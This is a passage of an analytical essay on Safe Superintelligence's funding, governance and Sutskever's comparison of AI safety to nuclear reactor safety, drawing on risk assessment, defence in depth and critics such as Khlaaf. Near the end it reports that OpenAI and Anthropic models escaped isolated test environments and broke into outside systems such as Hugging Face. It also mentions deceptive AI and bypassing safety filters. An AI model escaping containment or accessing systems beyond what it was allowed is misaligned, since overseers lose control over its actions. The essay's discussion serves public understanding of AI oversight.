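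The deal may not pay for SSI's expansion for long. If SSI was already spending $1 billion a year on compute, ten times as much compute would cost $10 billion a year at the same prices. The new chips should cost less per unit of computation, though probably not ten times less. So either SSI had been spending much less than $1 billion a year, in which case its gap with OpenAI was wider than estimated above, or it will soon need much more money. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it would focus on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself".

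### How much has SSI raised?

Published totals for SSI's funding range from about $2 billion to more than $7 billion. The most reliable is the $3 billion figure that Sutskever mentioned to Patel in November 2025, which equals the sum of the $1 billion and $2 billion rounds. The Decoder reported about $2 billion in July 2026, and may have counted only the second round. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), published on the day of the Nvidia deal, cited more than $7 billion from PitchBook, which collects data on private investments.

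It is unclear whether PitchBook's figure includes Nvidia's money. If it does, the figure is close to the $8 billion total of the earlier rounds plus $5 billion. But *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, treats it as the total before the deal. On that reading, SSI would have raised about $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026 without announcing it, and its total with Nvidia's commitment would be about $12 billion.

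Even $12 billion is small beside what SSI's rivals have. OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 would use up that amount in about three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) worked out from the company's filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it in late October 2026, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute.

### Who can overrule Sutskever?

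In its first two and a half years, SSI has avoided pressure from customers. It has launched nothing to match a competitor and has had no sales targets to meet. It has still needed ever more compute, a need Vance identified at the start, and has taken money from the companies that sell compute to meet that need. A larger company also bid for SSI and hired away its chief executive, even though it had no products.

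In August 2026 Globes reported an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It named Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Greenoaks among his backers, but did not identify the investors applying pressure or the source of the estimate. A month earlier SSI was still saying that it did not intend to sell AI products in the near future.

Outsiders cannot tell how well SSI could resist such pressure, because it has published no charter, shareholder agreement or list of directors. They do not know how the founders and investors divide the votes, whether investors can replace the chief executive or force a sale, or whether their returns are capped. Sutskever's "I said no" suggests that he had the final word in 2025, but his investors may simply have agreed with him, and Nvidia may since have received new rights in return for its money.

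Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had to disclose its governance arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz could work out from the filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it. He was not entirely happy with these terms, but he could read them. No comparable document supports SSI's promise that its investors are "aligned". The directors of a regular for-profit company normally answer to its shareholders, and nothing SSI has published would oblige its directors to turn down the next offer.

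## What "safe like nuclear safety" means

Sutskever told Vance little about what he meant by comparing SSI's goal to nuclear safety. According to CTech's account of the interview, SSI hopes for engineering breakthroughs that would build safety into the AI system, rather than protections applied while it runs. At a minimum, a safe superintelligence must not harm humanity on a large scale. Beyond that, it can be a force for good, perhaps guided by values that underlie liberal democracies, such as freedom and democracy.

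A chatbot's filter is an example of safety added to a system rather than built into it. The filter can stop the chatbot from giving out the recipe for a poison, but the model still contains the recipe, and anyone who gets past the filter can obtain it. Filters are also a weak defence against a system cleverer than the people who write them. A system with built-in safety would have no tendency to do harm. Sutskever did not tell Vance how SSI would achieve that.

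### The same comparison in 2023

Sutskever had already compared alignment to nuclear safety in July 2023, when he was co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. He told the investor Sven Strohband in an interview that people build a reactor for the energy, but have to make sure "it won't melt down even if there's an earthquake", or if someone smashes a truck into it. A forum user transcribed that part of the interview in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* (2023).

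Alignment was one of three problems Sutskever described, and a superintelligence as safe as a well-run reactor could still leave the other two unsolved. The second was that people with conflicting interests would control superintelligences. He hoped the systems would help solve this, since they would understand the world better than we do. The third was that even a good arrangement might not last, because natural selection acts on ideas and organisations too. He thought people might eventually have to become part AI.

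When Sutskever used the reactor comparison in 2023, he immediately brought up OpenAI's suggestion that an international organisation set standards for very powerful AI. He seems to have kept the comparison in 2024 but dropped the idea of outside standards. SSI's launch statement does not mention them, and neither CTech nor GZERO reports that he raised them with Vance.

### How nuclear safety works

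Reactor designers start with physics to make a reactor safe. In most power reactors, the water that cools the fuel also keeps the chain reaction going, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. The Chernobyl reactor lacked this property, and its reaction sped up as the water turned to steam. Inherent safety of this kind is the closest thing in nuclear engineering to what Sutskever calls built-in safety.

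Systems that stop the chain reaction are not enough on their own, because the fuel keeps producing heat afterward. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. Then the tsunami flooded the backup generators, cooling failed, and three cores melted.

Plants therefore also need barriers and backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes three barriers between the fuel and the public. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel pellets, a steel vessel up to a foot thick surrounds the core, and a building of reinforced concrete and steel encloses the vessel. Diesel generators can power the cooling pumps if the main supply fails. Engineers call this layering "defence in depth".

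Analysts then calculate how often all of this will fail, using steps set out in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core, and list the events that could start it, such as a broken cooling pipe. They estimate how often each event happens and how likely the safety systems are to fail in response. Then they multiply the two and add up the results for every route to core damage. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails one time in 100, that route would damage the core about once in 100,000 years.

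The NRC's goal is a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 for each reactor, according to What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. The world has a little over 400 power reactors. If 400 reactors each ran exactly that risk, there would be an average of 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 core damage accidents a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of at least one in any particular 25 years would be about 63%. The containment building may keep core damage from becoming a public disaster. The goal for a large and early release of radioactivity is 1 in 100,000, which for 400 reactors means an average of one every 250 years.

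These numbers are less certain than they look. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that estimates based on the worldwide accident record range from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor per year. Siu and colleagues think the highest figure is misleading because it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent and ignores differences between plants. But critics complained that the risk models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. The dispute was at least about published methods and a record of real accidents.

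Finally, the NRC, rather than the operator, decides whether a plant is safe enough. It sets safety goals, can refuse licences, attaches conditions to those it grants and sends inspectors to check compliance. One of its goals is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying from cancer.

### What SSI's plan has in common with it

SSI has said it aims to build a counterpart to a reactor's inherent safety features. It has not publicly described any counterpart to the barriers, which would be harder to build for software. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends defence in depth for AI but warns against copying the nuclear version directly. Backup hardware is less useful when a program fails, because a second copy will usually make the same mistake. AI systems also come in more designs and fail in more ways than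 reactors do. A misaligned superintelligence might also search for the weakest safeguard, which an earthquake cannot do.

SSI also has not published a failure rate or a method for calculating one, which may not be possible yet. A report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, on the use of AI in the nuclear industry found that AI's decisions are hard to interpret and that methods for validating it are still being developed. If inspectors cannot validate an AI that helps to run a power station, they could not certify a superintelligence.

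*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to produce positive evidence of safety, as reactor designers do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI and says safety cases can transfer from one field to the other. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

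The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf is more sceptical about how AI companies use the comparison. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) wrote that labs which keep invoking nuclear hazards "must be willing to take the analogy to completion" by accepting nuclear-style rules. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have given the word "safety" a new meaning. In engineering, it means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, even when the system does what its makers intended. Alignment is about whether the system follows those intentions, so a perfectly aligned system can still be unsafe.

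They also object to promises that an AI will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody defines such a catastrophe or specifies how unlikely it must be. Sutskever's minimum, no large-scale harm to humanity, leaves both undefined too. For comparison, the strictest grade on a common industrial scale allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that anyone can assess "general" safety at all, because engineers judge safety for a specific use. This is a problem for SSI, since a superintelligence is supposed to be good at nearly everything.

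SSI would need a much stricter numerical safety target than a nuclear reactor's. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis whom Khlaaf and Myers West discuss, suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for the yearly risk of death that nuclear power imposes on any one person. A superintelligence with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody would meet that limit, but over a century it would have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, which few people would call safe. Starr also thought societies judge the risk of many deaths at once separately from the risk to each individual.

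### Keeping safety "ahead"

Safe Superintelligence offers no safety target, only its launch pledge to keep safety ahead of capabilities. Checking that would require measuring both on a common scale, but developers have many tests for capability and no agreed unit for safety. A workable definition of "ahead" might be that a lab has shown, before it trains a system, that its methods can control one at least as capable. But the lab can test those methods only on existing systems, so some of the evidence will always be extrapolation.

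On the AI risk forum, one commenter asked when safety had ever been ahead of capabilities, and thought a lab could only be sure it was ahead if the lab stopped advancing capabilities until safety had advanced. Another wanted SSI to explain how it would measure safety's lead. To this commenter, the pledge could mean doing the bare minimum society will tolerate, or investing until independent experts agree that the lab has a 90% chance of solving alignment before it builds anything dangerous. The commenter wanted a panel of outside experts, not Sutskever, to judge the plan, and wanted most of the plan in place before construction began.

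This is a modest demand by nuclear standards. Even the 90% version leaves a one in ten chance that the lab does not solve the problem in time, which is tolerable only if the lab then stops. Starr would have demanded more, because he thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. SSI has not said who would make either judgement. Nvidia saw some of SSI's confidential research before investing in July 2026, but an investor's check on progress does not replace a safety review.

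Someone else on the forum replied that a lab that kept the pledge with integrity would do good, but would not stop other developers from releasing catastrophically unsafe systems. Sincerity matters because a lab with no customers could pause. But outsiders would need a way to tell a sincere lab from one that only claims to be. Another commenter noted that every notable AI safety company has made roughly the same promise.

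SSI could have shown how the pledge works when it announced, as Dina reported, that it would increase its compute tenfold within a year. But it does not appear to have said what its safety work had to achieve before that increase. Nor does it appear to have published any safety research or safety policy by December 2026. Google DeepMind has at least published a framework for its most capable models, which allowed Khlaaf and Myers West to criticise the framework for misusing the idea of a safety case.

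OpenAI, the company Sutskever left, has since produced a more specific proposal. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Everyone would then know in advance where a lab has to stop. Someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is a reason not to leave that decision to the lab. But outsiders could check such a limit much more easily than a promise to keep safety ahead.

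### Too narrow or impossible?

GZERO Media thought Sutskever's definition left too much out. It asked whether a system would still count as safe if it perpetuated racial bias, made up answers or deceived its users. It also joked that there should be better safeguards than keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, but Sutskever's comparison was with reactors. Its question about safety is still fair. Sutskever told Strohband that worrying about today's tools was "a very valid thing to do", but that his own concern lay elsewhere.

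Sutskever's fuller standard probably covers bias, since discrimination conflicts with the liberal values he suggested to Vance. Deception seems to belong in the minimum standard, because developers cannot rely on their tests of a system if they cannot trust what it tells them, and a deceptive superintelligence could hide the kind of danger he wants to prevent.

Khlaaf's 2023 article gives GZERO's complaint a stronger basis. Safety engineers assume that small failures compound, so nuclear regulators check every part of a plant, including the concrete. Her example is the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which she traces to a tiny software bug. If labs cannot prevent discrimination or cheap disinformation now, she argues, they have no grounds to think they can control something larger. Sutskever could answer that superintelligence will work differently and won't have today's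 faults. Skill in finding and correcting faults would still apply, though, and a lab that sells nothing gets less practice at it.

TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff made the opposite complaint, that the definition is too strong a promise. He thinks complete safety is an illusion and would have named the company "Responsible Superintelligence", because the most any AI company can promise is to act responsibly. But Siu and colleagues explain that people regard an activity as safe when they judge its risks acceptable, and engineers do not use the word to mean free of all risk. A safe superintelligence is not a contradiction in that sense, although SSI would have to say what risk it considers acceptable. "Responsible" is also a weaker word, since a company can behave responsibly and still build something dangerous.

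### An AI that cares about sentient life

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel more specifically what he thought should be built in. He said the best thing to make would be an AI that is robustly aligned to care about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. As evidence he cited human empathy for animals, which he suspects arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. A commenter on the 2023 transcript remembered a similar theme from Sutskever's other interviews, in which superintelligent AIs would think of themselves as something like parents and of people as their children.

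He also hinted at how such care might become reliable. He suggested that an AI's grasp of human values is fragile for the same reason its other skills are, which is that it generalises badly from what it has learned. Better generalisation, which SSI is trying to achieve anyway, might then solve part of the alignment problem. That would explain why SSI said in its launch statement that it approaches safety and capabilities "in tandem". It would also make the pledge harder to check, because the same advance would improve both and it would be hard to tell which was ahead.

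Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about all sentient life might give humans very little weight. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one, but thought labs should have it on a short list of ideas. He added that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he did not know how to do it. OpenAI's proposal a year later has a similar aim.

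Patel's objection is serious because the idea could violate Sutskever's own minimum. An AI that weighed all sentient beings equally might accept large-scale harm to humanity to benefit a larger number of AIs. The argument from empathy is shaky too. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be sentient, and people who feel for animals still kill billions of them for food every year. Sutskever acknowledged that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough, and warned that we might dislike the results if a very powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. Parental care also doesn't fit easily with the democratic values he mentioned to Vance, since parents usually make decisions for their small children.

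### Harm before release

SSI's plan assumes that it can work on a dangerous system in private until the system is safe. An OpenAI test in July 2026 showed that keeping a model private does not ensure that it is contained. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Khlaaf and Myers West had called the idea that AI models might act autonomously and inflict harm speculative. These incidents weaken that part of their case and strengthen the argument for nuclear-style barriers.

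Nuclear regulation applies before a plant sells any electricity. Siu and colleagues note that the operator of a new American reactor must meet the NRC's requirements for its risk assessment by the time it first loads fuel. The Chernobyl disaster began during a test. For an AI lab, the equivalent of loading fuel is probably first training or running a system capable of serious harm, which at SSI could happen years before any release. The straight shot would lengthen the time between the two, and SSI has not explained how it would contain its systems in the meantime.

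On the day Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, it launched an alliance to build and share open-source AI safety tools, partly in response to the OpenAI incident. The founding members that 余 names do not include SSI, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Continual learning would make containment and testing even harder. Globes reported in August 2026 that earlier attempts to let models learn while in use had sometimes removed their safety restraints. The unnamed experts it cited believed SSI had solved this problem, but Globes also reported that nobody could be certain SSI had built a safer model. A reactor's operator has to keep the risk assessment up to date for as long as the plant runs. An AI that rewrites its own weights as it reads would need similar reassessment, because the system in use next month would no longer be the one its makers had tested.
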